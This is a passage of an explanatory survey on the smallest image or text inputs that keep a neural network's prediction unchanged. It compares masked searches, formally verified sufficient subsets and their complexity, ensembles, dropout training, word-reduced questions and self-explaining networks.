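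### Why starting from noise and deleting pixels give different results

A made-up four-pixel example shows how the same condition can lead to a perfect stroke or to noise. Each pixel ranges from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a late neuron adds up all four. The original picture is (1, 1, 0, 0), a white stroke on the left, so the neuron's value is 2.

Suppose a search deletes pixels by painting them black and has to keep the sum unchanged. Painting the other two pixels black doesn't affect the sum, but deleting either white pixel would lower it to 1, so the search ends with the complete stroke.

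Suppose the search starts from the noise (0.4, 0.6, 0.3, 0.5), which adds up to 1.8. Every pixel has the same effect on the sum, so gradient descent raises all of them equally and reaches (0.45, 0.65, 0.35, 0.55). The neuron's value is now exactly 2, but the picture is still grey noise. If the search also had to match an earlier layer with a separate neuron for each pixel, it would have to turn the noise into the stroke.

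Real networks constrain the input even less at their late stages. A ResNet-50 usually takes 150,528 numbers (three colour values for each of 224 by 224 pixels), and its last stage outputs 1,000. Very different pictures can produce almost the same output, and a search that starts from noise will tend to find one that still looks like noise. A deletion search can't reach such pictures, because every pixel must either keep its original value or take the filling.

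The readable strokes in Xu's digits may therefore come from the starting picture rather than from anything the neurons captured. Feather and colleagues similarly note that, in their own test, a network that passed the picture on unchanged would produce perfectly recognisable metamers.

Starting from a real picture doesn't guarantee a readable result, of course, as the CIFAR-10 subsets show.

The results for digits and metamers also conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different layers. Xu preserved the on/off state of neurons in every layer, including the first, which responds directly to the pixels. Metamers that match an early stage are usually also recognisable. Late-stage metamers are unrecognisable when the search doesn't constrain the early layers.

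One could test Xu's interpretation by starting from noise and searching for a picture with the same full on/off pattern as a given digit. If people could read the digit in the resulting picture, the pattern itself would contain the digit's shape, but if they saw only noise, the readable strokes in Xu's images must have come from the starting picture.

Matching several networks at once may also narrow the choice of pictures, because each network ignores different things. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) used four convolutional networks, switching to the next one every ten steps. They matched layers at 20, 50 and 80 per cent of each network's depth. Metamers from late layers of single networks were still unrecognisable, but those from the group looked recognisable to the researchers. A group of four transformers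 didn't produce the same improvement.

Lukas and colleagues used other networks in place of human viewers. On average, these networks gave the expected label to 48, 55 and 42 per cent of the metamers at the three depths, whereas late-layer metamers in most earlier experiments had scored below 20 per cent. They justify using networks by citing Feather and colleagues, who found that people and networks agreed closely. But Feather and colleagues tested metamers made to match one network at a time. Other convolutional networks might recognise a picture made to match several networks of the same kind, even if it were no clearer to people.

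## Subsets that suffice whatever the missing pixels contain

The masked subsets described so far are sufficient with one particular filling, such as black or the dataset average. Researchers who apply formal logic to neural networks count a set of pixels as sufficient only if the network gives the same label whatever the other pixels contain. There are too many possible fillings to try one at a time, so they use verification programs, as Geng and colleagues did for activation patterns.

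Let $x$ be the original picture, $f(x)$ its label and $S$ the set of kept pixels. The condition is

$$\forall x':\quad \big(x'_i=x_i \text{ for every } i\in S\big)\;\Rightarrow\; f(x')=f(x)$$

A set of pixels is sufficient if every picture that agrees with the original on those pixels gets the original's label. A sufficient set that contains no smaller sufficient set is called an abductive explanation, or a sufficient reason. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) points out that the whole picture would qualify if smaller sufficient sets were not ruled out.

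Unlike with masking, a sufficient set here stays sufficient when a pixel is added, because fixing that pixel's value only reduces the number of pictures that must get the same label. A 1-minimal set therefore contains no smaller sufficient set, although a different sufficient set may have fewer pixels.

### A dark pixel as part of the reason

The four-pixel network from the comparison of activation patterns can be extended with a fifth pixel, $x_5$, which is dark in the original picture and subtracts 2 from the score when lit:

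$$z=2h_1+0.1h_2-2x_5-1$$

The original picture is now (1, 1, 1, 1, 0). Its score is still 3.1, so the network assigns it to class A, as it does any picture with a score above zero.

$x_1$ alone is still sufficient with a black filling, because black leaves $x_5$ dark, but it is not sufficient for every filling. If a filling makes $x_2$ dark and $x_5$ bright, the score is 2 − 2 − 1 = −1 and the label changes to B.

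Adding either of two pixels solves this:

- If $x_1$ and $x_2$ stay fixed, $h_1$ is 2 and the score is at least 4 − 2 − 1 = 1.
- If $x_1$ and $x_5$ stay fixed, $h_1$ is at least 1 and nothing is subtracted for $x_5$, so the score is at least 2 − 1 = 1.

The absence of a stroke can therefore be part of the reason for a label. An image looks like a 3 partly because the digit's left side is open, and filling in that side would make it look like an 8. Masking with black hides this, because dark pixels keep their true value even when the search removes them. A viewer also can't tell which dark pixels were kept unless the missing ones are shown in a different colour.

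A weaker, probabilistic condition requires only that most fillings preserve the label. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) calls a set $\delta$-relevant if

$$P\big(f(y)=f(x)\mid y_S=x_S\big)\ge\delta$$

where $y$ is a random picture. Suppose $x_1$ stays fixed and each of the other four pixels has an even chance of being dark or bright. The label is A for all eight fillings in which $x_2$ is bright, and for the four in which $x_2$ and $x_5$ are both dark. That makes 12 out of 16, so $x_1$ alone passes if $\delta$ is 0.7 but not if it is 0.9.

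Under this condition, adding a pixel to the subset can again reduce the share of fillings that preserve the label. If $x_5$ had been bright in the original, the score would have been 1.1 and the label still A. Keeping $x_1$ would preserve the label for 75 per cent of fillings, but keeping $x_5$ as well would lower this to 50 per cent, because $x_2$ would then have to be bright for the label to stay A.

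### Why nobody computes the smallest subset

Checking a subset with the missing pixels masked takes one run of the network, but checking it against every possible way of filling in those pixels is much harder. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proves that this second check is co-NP-complete for networks with several layers. A single filling that changes the label rules out a subset, but no known method can always find such a filling, or show that none exists, in a reasonable time.

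They also prove that it is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete to decide whether a sufficient subset of at most $k$ pixels exists. As *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) explains, this class contains questions of the form "is there a $u$ such that, for every $v$, a condition holds?" Here, $u$ is a choice of pixels and $v$ is a filling of the others. Even a program that could check any subset instantly would still have to find a sufficient one among a vast number. The problem is easy for a perceptron, which only adds up weighted inputs, because a program can rank the pixels by importance and check whether the top $k$ are sufficient.

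The probabilistic version is no easier in general. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) proves that it is complete for NP$^{\text{PP}}$, a class that computer scientists assume to be much harder than NP. The proof is for Boolean circuits, which the paper treats as special cases of neural networks. The paper also shows that for an input with $d$ pixels, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a subset within a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the smallest, for any $\alpha$ above zero. Returning the whole picture is already within a factor of $d$ if at least one pixel is needed, so the best possible guarantee is hardly better.

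These results concern the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to analyse. In practice, researchers look for a 1-minimal subset, which takes about one check per pixel, and limit the time for each check. If a check runs out of time, they keep the pixel. The final subset is still guaranteed to be sufficient, but it may contain unnecessary pixels.

### Allowing only small changes

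Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, also limit how far the other pixels can change. Each one must stay within a distance $\epsilon$ of its original value:

$$\forall x':\quad \big(x'_i=x_i \text{ for } i\in S,\;\; |x'_i-x_i|\le\epsilon \text{ for } i\notin S\big)\;\Rightarrow\; f(x')=f(x)$$

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, $\epsilon=1$ lets the missing pixels take any values in that range. The choice of $\epsilon$ greatly affects the result, as the five-pixel example shows.

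| $\epsilon$ | Smallest sufficient subset |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | No pixels |
| 0.5 | $x_1$ |
| 1 | $x_1$ and $x_2$, or $x_1$ and $x_5$ |

VeriX tests pixels one at a time, starting with those whose alteration lowers the network's confidence least. It lets each pixel vary along with those already freed, and runs a verification program to check whether any allowed change can alter the label. If the program proves that none can, the pixel stays free. If the program finds a picture with a different label, VeriX keeps the pixel fixed and saves that picture as a counterfactual.

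A verification program can cover infinitely many pictures by calculating with ranges. With $x_1$ and $x_2$ fixed in the five-pixel network, $h_1$ is 2, while $h_2$ and $x_5$ each lie between 0 and 1. So the score lies between 1 and 3.1 and can't fall to zero. In larger networks, such ranges often become too wide to prove anything. The program then has to split the problem into cases, such as a particular neuron being on or off, and the number of cases can grow exponentially.

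### What the verified subsets look like

For a handwritten 2, VeriX kept pixels along the white stroke and others in the black background. Wu and colleagues suggest that the dark pixels on the left and in the middle help rule out a 0 or a 3, much as $x_5$ rules out class B. For a 1, they coloured the kept pixels whose counterfactuals the network labelled 8, 5 or 2. Few people would recognise a digit from the dark pixels alone. A person can understand a reason such as "there is no stroke here, so it isn't an 8", but would need the counterfactual to see it.

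In GTSRB, a collection of German traffic sign pictures, the kept pixels mostly lay within the sign, for example on an arrow or the number 50. For signs with an irregular dark symbol, such as the road works sign, the essential pixels were in the white area around the symbol. The kept pixels in MNIST digits were more scattered, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the network relying on the absence of white pixels to rule out other digits.

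The size of the subset also depends on the order in which the method checks the pixels. On MNIST digits, VeriX kept an average of 294 pixels when it checked them in random order and 181 when it started with the least sensitive.

Later methods mainly reduce computing time. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, merge neurons that behave alike into a smaller network whose output ranges always contain the original network's output. Any subset that is sufficient for the smaller network is therefore sufficient for the original. If the proof fails, they split some of the merged neurons and try again. With a time limit of 100 seconds, this left an average of 204 pixels on MNIST, compared with 409 for the standard search. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 1,000 seconds, it left 308 instead of 449. Given enough time, both searches would reach the same subset.

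Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, free many pixels at once. Checking each pixel separately can't justify this, because pixels that are harmless to change alone may alter the label together. In the five-pixel example, changing only $x_2$ or only $x_5$ leaves the label at A, but changing both makes it B. Their method therefore adds up the largest contribution each pixel in a group could make towards another class, and frees the group only if the total can't change the label. They then run VeriX+, the successor to VeriX, to remove any pixels that are still unnecessary. The resulting subsets were smaller than those from VeriX+ alone for three of the four networks in their main comparison, although they describe the reduction as consistent. For the fourth, a fully connected traffic-sign network, the average size rose from 313 pixels to 333, while the time fell from 56 seconds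 to 9.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) tested much larger networks, including one with about 230,000 neurons trained to resist small changes to its input. The table compares average results from several studies. The times come from different computers, so they give only a rough idea of how much computation is needed.

| Study | Pictures and network | $\epsilon$ | Pixels kept | Time per picture |
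|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | MNIST | 0.05 | 181 (23%) | 3 minutes |
| Wu and colleagues | GTSRB | 0.005 | 357 (35%) | 14 minutes |
| Boumazouza and colleagues | MNIST, convolutional | 0.05 | 114 (14%) | 34 seconds |
| De Palma and colleagues | MNIST, 20 neurons | 0.1 | 71 (9%) | About a minute or less |
| De Palma and colleagues | MNIST, 230,000 neurons | 0.25 | 452 (58%) | 4 hours |

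The last row covers only three digits. For another digit, with the same network and $\epsilon$, De Palma and colleagues call the subset "too large to be meaningful". The limits of the verification program may account for much of the size of such subsets. For the three digits in the table, the program never found a change that altered the label, so every pixel that VeriX-style rules kept, 452 on average, was kept because a check was inconclusive.

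De Palma and colleagues therefore propose listing undecided pixels separately and letting them vary in later checks, which makes it easier to find a change that alters the label. For the same three digits, this method found such a change for an average of 207 pixels and left an average of 249 undecided. For the other digit, the decisive pixels covered only a small part of the image, and De Palma and colleagues judge that these pixels point to an understandable change from one digit to another. However, because the undecided pixels also vary, some of these label changes may not depend on the pixel under test.

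### Larger than masked subsets, but not shown to be clearer

A subset that suffices for every filling also suffices for a black or average one, so if both searches only have to preserve the label, the smallest guaranteed subset can't be smaller than the smallest masked one. Wu and colleagues warn that when $\epsilon$ is large, very few pixels may be free to change. The kept pixels may then be readable because they are most of the picture, as with digits that keep their full activation pattern.

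This comparison doesn't hold when $\epsilon$ is small, because the removed pixels stay close to their original values. With $\epsilon=0.05$, a removed white pixel can fall only from 1 to 0.95, whereas masking would change it to 0, so the network still receives almost the whole digit. A subset can therefore pass the verified test but fail when all the other pixels are black. For one handwritten 0, VeriX didn't need to keep any pixels at $\epsilon=0.01$. This shows that the label stays the same when pixels change by up to 1 per cent, but not that the network would classify a blank picture as a 0.

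Masked subsets can also fail the verified test. Bassan and colleagues ran the method of Carter and colleagues on 100 images from each dataset, then tested the resulting subsets by allowing small changes to the other pixels. None of the CIFAR-10 subsets passed, while 6 per cent did on GTSRB and no more than a quarter on MNIST. These failures may mainly show that small changes can fool the network, because when the kept subset is small, the test lets almost the whole picture vary, much as an ordinary adversarial attack does. They are not strong evidence that the subsets are insufficient when the other pixels are masked.

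The verified subsets are still much larger in practice. Bassan and colleagues kept 308 pixels on CIFAR-10, more than ten times the 22 to 26 that Carter and colleagues found, though the networks and conditions differ.

It is unknown whether people find the larger subsets clearer, since these papers compare size and running time and don't test human viewers. Boumazouza and colleagues argue that a smaller explanation is strictly better as long as it remains sufficient, and Bassan and colleagues also treat smaller subsets as more meaningful. However, Carter and colleagues' volunteers recognised objects better when they saw more pixels, though such human evidence is limited. A fair test would show people verified and masked subsets of the same size, with missing pixels in a colour such as blue so that viewers could tell them from dark ones.

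### Fillings that never occur

A subset that suffices for every filling must work even with fillings that no camera would produce, such as random static. Missingness bias shows that a network may respond arbitrarily to unfamiliar pictures, so a pixel could belong to an explanation only because some unrealistic filling changes the network's answer when that pixel isn't fixed. Wu and colleagues object similarly to earlier formal methods, which allowed any possible input, so they limit the changes to $\epsilon$.

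A small $\epsilon$ excludes random static, but it still allows small alterations chosen to fool the network, which, like static, are unlikely to occur naturally. It also excludes many realistic changes. If a network recognises pandas partly by the bamboo around them, the useful comparison is a panda in a bare enclosure, but that picture differs from the original by far more than 5 per cent per pixel.

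Wu and colleagues themselves give a medical example in which larger changes matter. An explanation might attribute a diagnosis only to a patient's skin lesions, even though people with similar lesions but different skin tones get different diagnoses. A verified explanation could reveal the dependence on skin tone only if it allowed skin tone to vary by a realistic amount.

The probabilistic condition could give likely fillings more weight, so that strange ones would hardly matter. That requires a good model of which pictures are likely. The complexity proofs instead treat all black-and-white pictures as equally likely, and almost all of those look like static.

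We can also require the label to stay the same only for realistic pictures. If no real digit has $x_1$ and $x_5$ bright while $x_2$ is dark, then $x_1$ alone is sufficient again. Restricting what the missing pixels can contain can therefore make a sufficient subset smaller, so that the absence of a stroke is no longer part of the reason for the label.

It is hard to choose which pictures to test. If the set contains only the photographs in a dataset, the exact colours of a few pixels may match just one photograph. Those pixels would then count as sufficient even if the network ignored them, because there would be no other picture to test. Combining parts of different pictures gives more pictures to test, but they may not look realistic. Wu and colleagues used such combinations to test Anchors, a tool that looks for parts of a picture that usually preserve the label. Of 100 MNIST explanations,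 85 preserved the label in all of 10 combinations with other digits, but only 37 did so in all of 1,000.

A generative model could fill in the missing area with more plausible content, such as a different background for the panda. The result would then depend on that model, and a proof would have to cover everything the model could generate, not just a sample. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) examines the computational problems that arise when explanations are restricted to realistic inputs.

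## Whether other training or architectures leave more recognisable inputs

Most of the networks described so far were trained only to give the right label, which does not favour the parts of a picture that people recognise. Carter and colleagues tried three alternatives on CIFAR-10: combining several networks, hiding some pixels during training, and using a network trained to resist adversarial attacks. The first two made the sufficient subsets larger. It is less clear whether they also made the subsets easier to recognise, because no viewers saw the results.

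### Ensembles, hidden pixels and robust training

Carter and colleagues trained five copies of each of their three network designs from different random starting values, then averaged the copies' class scores to form an ensemble. The ResNet18 ensemble classified 96.1 per cent of the test pictures correctly, compared with 95.2 per cent for a single ResNet18. The ensembles' sufficient subsets were larger than those of the individual networks in them.

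Carter and colleagues explain both improvements in the same way. A subset that suffices for one network rarely suffices for another, so an ensemble needs pixels that several members classify confidently. With two classes, a probability of 0.99 requires one class's score to lead the other's by about 4.6. If, for example, a subset produces that lead in one of five networks and no lead in the other four, the average lead is 0.92 and the ensemble's probability is only 0.71. To reach 0.99, the search usually has to keep pixels that the other members respond to as well.

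The ensemble's subset may therefore be little more than its members' small subsets combined, and the published examples do show it using pixels from those subsets. The five members' subsets are unreadable individually, and combining them doesn't necessarily make them readable.

The second change was input dropout, which gave each pixel in both the training and test pictures a 20 per cent chance of being replaced by the average value. This also enlarged the subsets. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

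| Network | CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | −1.5 | +6.0 | −2.1 |
| ResNet18 | −1.0 | +5.3 | −2.6 |
| VGG16 | −2.6 | +6.3 | −5.2 |

Dropout helped on the corrupted pictures but hurt on the new, undamaged ones in CIFAR-10.1. Carter and colleagues suspect that dropping pixels at random disrupts the meaningless patterns that networks otherwise learn. Training with missing pixels may also stop a network from responding too strongly to isolated dots on a plain background. But only a fifth of the pixels were missing in training, compared with more than nine-tenths in the test, so dropout probably removes only part of that problem.

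For the third comparison, Carter and colleagues took an existing network that had been trained on pictures altered to mislead it. Earlier work had suggested that such robust networks rely on more meaningful features. The example subsets look as meaningless as the others, although the network classifies them with at least 99 per cent confidence. These examples show that robust training doesn't prevent unreadable subsets, but not whether it makes such subsets rarer or larger, and the paper gives no average size for this network. The same applies to a vision transformer they tried on ImageNet, for which they also show only examples.

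### Whether a larger subset is easier to recognise

Carter and colleagues count a larger subset of pixels as an improvement because their four volunteers classified pictures better when they saw more pixels. But all the pictures in that test came from single networks with ordinary training, not from ensembles or networks trained with dropout.

Even if the relationship held for those networks, the benefit would be small. A straight line through the volunteers' three average scores rises by about 1.1 points for each additional 1 per cent of the picture, so doubling a subset from 2.5 to 5 per cent of the picture would raise people's accuracy by less than 3 points.

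Subsets can also grow for reasons unrelated to what a network has learned. Correcting ResNet18's overconfidence, for instance, enlarged its subsets without making them any more meaningful. An ensemble or a dropout network may also be less confident on sparse pictures, so the search has to keep more pixels to reach 0.99 confidence. Carter and colleagues avoid comparing subset size with accuracy across networks because the networks are uncalibrated, but their comparison between ensembles and single networks has the same weakness.

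Comparing different pictures within one network avoids this problem. Carter and colleagues found smaller pixel subsets for misclassified pictures in all three designs, at every confidence threshold and on both ordinary and corrupted pictures. The networks were less confident about the misclassified pictures to begin with, which should have made those subsets larger, so confidence can't explain the difference. The mix of classes might explain it, because subset size varies a good deal with the predicted class and a network doesn't spread its mistakes evenly across classes. If it often mistakes other things for a class that needs few pixels, its mistakes will have small subsets on average, even if the evidence behind them is no worse than the evidence behind its correct answers.

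Kelly and colleagues found the opposite pattern in all 15 of their networks. In one ConvNeXt network, the average set covered 7.5 per cent of a correctly classified picture and 12.2 per cent of a misclassified one. The studies included different mistakes, which may partly explain the disagreement. Carter and colleagues included a mistake only if the network's confidence in it reached the threshold, whereas Kelly and colleagues also included less confident mistakes. A confident mistake may come from a few pixels that strongly suggest the wrong class. This difference is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement, because the CIFAR-10 pattern also held at the lower thresholds, which let in less confident mistakes.

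### Questions cut to a word or two

Experiments on text come closer to testing recognisability itself. A model that reads sentences accepts inputs of different lengths, so an experimenter can delete words without putting a filling in their place. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, did this with three models, then gave people the same tasks:

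- In reading comprehension, the model finds the answer to a question in a paragraph. Feng and colleagues shortened only the question.
- In textual entailment, the model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. They shortened only the second sentence.
- In visual question answering, the model answers a question about a picture. They shortened only the question.

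At each step, the search used a gradient to estimate how much the model's confidence would fall without each word, then deleted one of the words that mattered least. It followed up to five alternatives at a time to find the shortest version for which the model still gave the same answer. On average, 2.3 words remained in reading comprehension, 1.5 in entailment and 2.3 in visual question answering. The search set no minimum confidence, but confidence fell only slightly on the first two tasks and rose on the third.

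One question asked what Tesla had spent Astor's money on. The search cut it to "did", and the model's confidence in the correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Another question asked where the Broncos had practised, and its accompanying paragraph gave the practice grounds of two American football teams. The search removed "Broncos" first. A reader could no longer tell which team the question meant, but the model still gave the Broncos' practice ground with a confidence of about 0.9.

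For each task, Feng and colleagues took 200 examples that the model had answered correctly. One group of online workers answered the full versions and another answered the reduced ones. Other workers compared each reduced version with one of the same length made by deleting words at random and chose the one they preferred. The table gives the results in per cent, including those for models given the extra training described below. For reading comprehension, accuracy measures how much the words of a person's answer overlap with those of the correct answer.

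| Task | Accuracy, full text | Accuracy, reduced text | Accuracy, reduced text after extra training | Preferred to random words | Preferred to random words after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 | 53.7 | 62.8 |
| Entailment: follows | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 | 42.3 | 50.6 |
| Entailment: neither | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.5 | 50.6 | 58.9 |
| Entailment: contradicts | 76.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 | 49.9 | 56.9 |
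| Visual questions | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 | 61.6 | 61.9 |

People did much worse on most of the reduced texts, and in four of the five rows they had little or no preference for the model's words over random ones. The entailment rows are hard to interpret separately because someone who can't make sense of a fragment may tend to answer "neither" or "contradicts", and would then be correct in those rows by default. Averaged over the three entailment rows, accuracy fell from 69 to 47 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

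The people and the models also still had the unshortened half of the input. If a paragraph contains one prominent fact, that fact is a good guess whatever the question. The word "did" may therefore contribute almost nothing to the model's answer, much as a single dot may have added little to the label of one of Xu's digits.

Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, because the models were trained to answer complete questions but never to be unsure about fragments. Training for too long is a common cause of overconfidence, so they also tested versions saved earlier in training, but the results were similar.

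The reduced sentences also worked on another model more often than sufficient pixels usually do. When Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced entailment examples to a model with a different design, it chose the same label 81.3 per cent of the time, although there were only three labels to choose from. Earlier researchers had found that a model could learn to label this dataset from the second sentences alone, so single words evidently carry hints about the label, and different models could learn the same ones. These hints are real patterns in the data, but someone who hasn't studied the dataset has no reason to know them.

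In *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models Through Program Simplification*, Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021) applied delta debugging to models that take program code as input. They could often delete most of a program, sometimes 90 per cent or more, without changing the prediction.

### Training a model to be unsure

The extra training in the table uses the fragments themselves. Feng and colleagues reduced every training example, then trained the models further to answer the full examples correctly and to be as unsure as possible about the reduced ones. They measured uncertainty by entropy, $\mathbb{H}$, which is zero when a model gives one answer all the probability and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. The training maximises

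$$\sum_{(x,y)}\log f(y\mid x)+\lambda\sum_{\tilde x}\mathbb{H}\big(f(y\mid\tilde x)\big)$$

where $x$ is a full example, $y$ its correct answer, $\tilde x$ a reduced example and $\lambda$ a weight.

Accuracy on full examples hardly changed, but the search stopped earlier, so the average reduced question in reading comprehension grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words. The question about Tesla became "spend Astor money on ?", and the model's confidence in its answer was 0.52 instead of 0.91. Training on randomly shortened examples of the same lengths had no such benefit.

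People regained about two-fifths of the accuracy they had lost in reading comprehension and about a third in visual question answering. In entailment, average accuracy rose only from 47 to 49 per cent, and it fell slightly for the pairs labelled "neither", even though the reduced sentences had become longer.

The random versions were as long as the model's, so longer fragments alone wouldn't make people prefer the model's words. That preference rose clearly in every row except visual questions, which suggests that the training also changed which words remained. Some of the increase may still be due to length, because a good selection is easier to tell from a random one in five words than in two.

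This is much better evidence than an increase in subset size, and the same experiment would work with pictures. A researcher could train an image network to be unsure about its own sufficient subsets, repeat the search, and show people the old subsets, the new ones and random pixels in equal numbers.

### Networks that select their own subsets

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, make the subset part of the network's output. For each picture, the network gives a label and a score between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and the pixels that score at least 0.5 form the subset. During training, the network then classifies the picture a second time with the other pixels altered. The training minimises a sum of three penalties:

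$$L=L_{\text{pred}}+\lambda L_{\text{faith}}+\xi L_{\text{card}}$$

Training penalises wrong labels, a different label on the altered picture, and high pixel scores. The last penalty keeps the subset small. The method needs no search after training, and it produced a subset for an ImageNet photograph in about a ten-thousandth of a second, compared with more than four minutes for Carter and colleagues' search.

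On handwritten digits, Bassan and colleagues trained one network for each of three ways of altering the other pixels.

| Other pixels | Average subset | Pictures that kept their label | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 23.7% (186 pixels) | 96.5% | −1.26 |
| Changed by at most 0.12, in the most misleading way | 1.4% (11 pixels) | 99.3% | +0.15 |
| Random values | 0.65% (5 pixels) | 99.1% | +0.36 |

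The subset for a digit can contain 5 pixels or 186, depending on how the experimenter treats the other pixels. As with the verified subsets, the 11 pixels in the second row may not be enough on their own, because the network still receives almost the whole digit.

The 5 pixels in the third row are harder to explain, since everything else is noise and a person could hardly recognise a digit from them. The same network selects the pixels and classifies the result, so it may have learned a code, as L2X did. Pure black or white pixels are rare in random noise, so a few of them in particular positions could indicate which of the ten digits was in the original image. A separate network like EVAL-X would help to test this.

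The weight $\xi$ also affects the size of the subset. When Bassan and colleagues lowered it almost to zero, the subset settled at half the picture, apparently because the pixel scores stayed close to their random starting values. A large subset from a network with such a low $\xi$ may therefore contain many pixels that the network doesn't need.

For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they allowed only the small misleading changes. The subsets averaged 13 per cent of a CIFAR-10 picture, about 15 times as much as Carter and colleagues' search kept on an ordinary network. On ImageNet, the subsets averaged 0.46 per cent of a photograph, about three times as much as the search kept. The subsets also preserved the label somewhat more often than the search's did. Accuracy fell by 2 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 on ImageNet.

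The results for film reviews are easier to judge. In 98 per cent of reviews, 29 per cent of the words were enough to preserve the label when the rest were replaced by a placeholder the model had seen in earlier training. In one negative review, the words kept included "Don't" and "off". When random words were used as replacements instead, the model kept half of the review, including longer phrases such as "really hard". Bassan and colleagues find both selections intuitive, but they did not test whether readers could tell from them if the review was positive or negative. They measured size, speed and how often the label stayed the same.

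### Differences between architectures

The table groups the 15 networks of Kelly and colleagues by architecture, three to a group, and gives the share of the picture the networks needed to keep the same top class.

| Architecture | Average share of the picture needed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.0–8.1% | 88.0–89.4% |
| EVA | 5.4–7.0% | 89.0–89.4% |
| ViT | 9.9–15.6% | 87.2–90.0% |
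| ResNet-152 | 13.4–14.4% | 82.8–84.2% |
| Inception | 23.0–25.0% | 80.0–84.0% |

ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and EVA, a transformer, need the smallest share of the picture. ViT, also a transformer, needs more, so the difference isn't simply between transformers and convolutional networks. The groups also differ in training data, number of parameters and input size, so the study can't show that architecture alone explains the result. Input size also affects what the percentages mean, because 5 per cent of a 448 by 448 picture contains four times as many pixels as 5 per cent of a 224 by 224 one and can therefore show the same area in more detail.

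The most accurate networks here have some of the smallest sets, whereas in Carter and colleagues' experiment the more accurate ensembles had larger ones. Kelly and colleagues consider two explanations for a very small set. The network may be overfitting and "myopic", ignoring most of the picture. Or it may be good at classifying partly blanked-out pictures, while Inception needs a quarter of the picture because the blank areas interfere with its classification. Measuring how well each network classifies randomly masked pictures would help to decide between these explanations.

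Different architectures also relied on different parts of the same picture. Kelly and colleagues took the most accurate network of each type and compared the pixels that each pair of networks relied on. They measured the overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the combined size of the two sets. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets that share no pixels. The averages ranged from 0.14 for EVA and Inception to 0.30 for ConvNeXt and ViT.

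The sizes of the sets limit these scores. If one set covers 5 per cent of a picture and another 22 per cent, the coefficient can't exceed about 0.37, and two such sets placed at random would score about 0.08. The networks therefore agree more than they would by chance, though some of that agreement may only reflect objects' tendency to be near the middle of photographs. In one photograph of a pinwheel, only two of the five networks' sets shared any pixels.

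The location of the kept pixels doesn't determine how a network classifies them. In a photograph of a room with a large screen, a ConvNeXt network and an EVA network kept very similar pixels, but the first labelled the picture "television" and the second "home theater". In a photograph labelled "grey fox", the best networks all predicted "hyena" and kept pixels from the middle and rear of the body. None kept the tail, whose black stripe and tip help people to identify the animal. A viewer might well recognise fur in those pixels but be unable to tell which animal it belongs to.

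A limited search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment in which people tried to recognise the minimal inputs of current vision transformers or of vision-language models.
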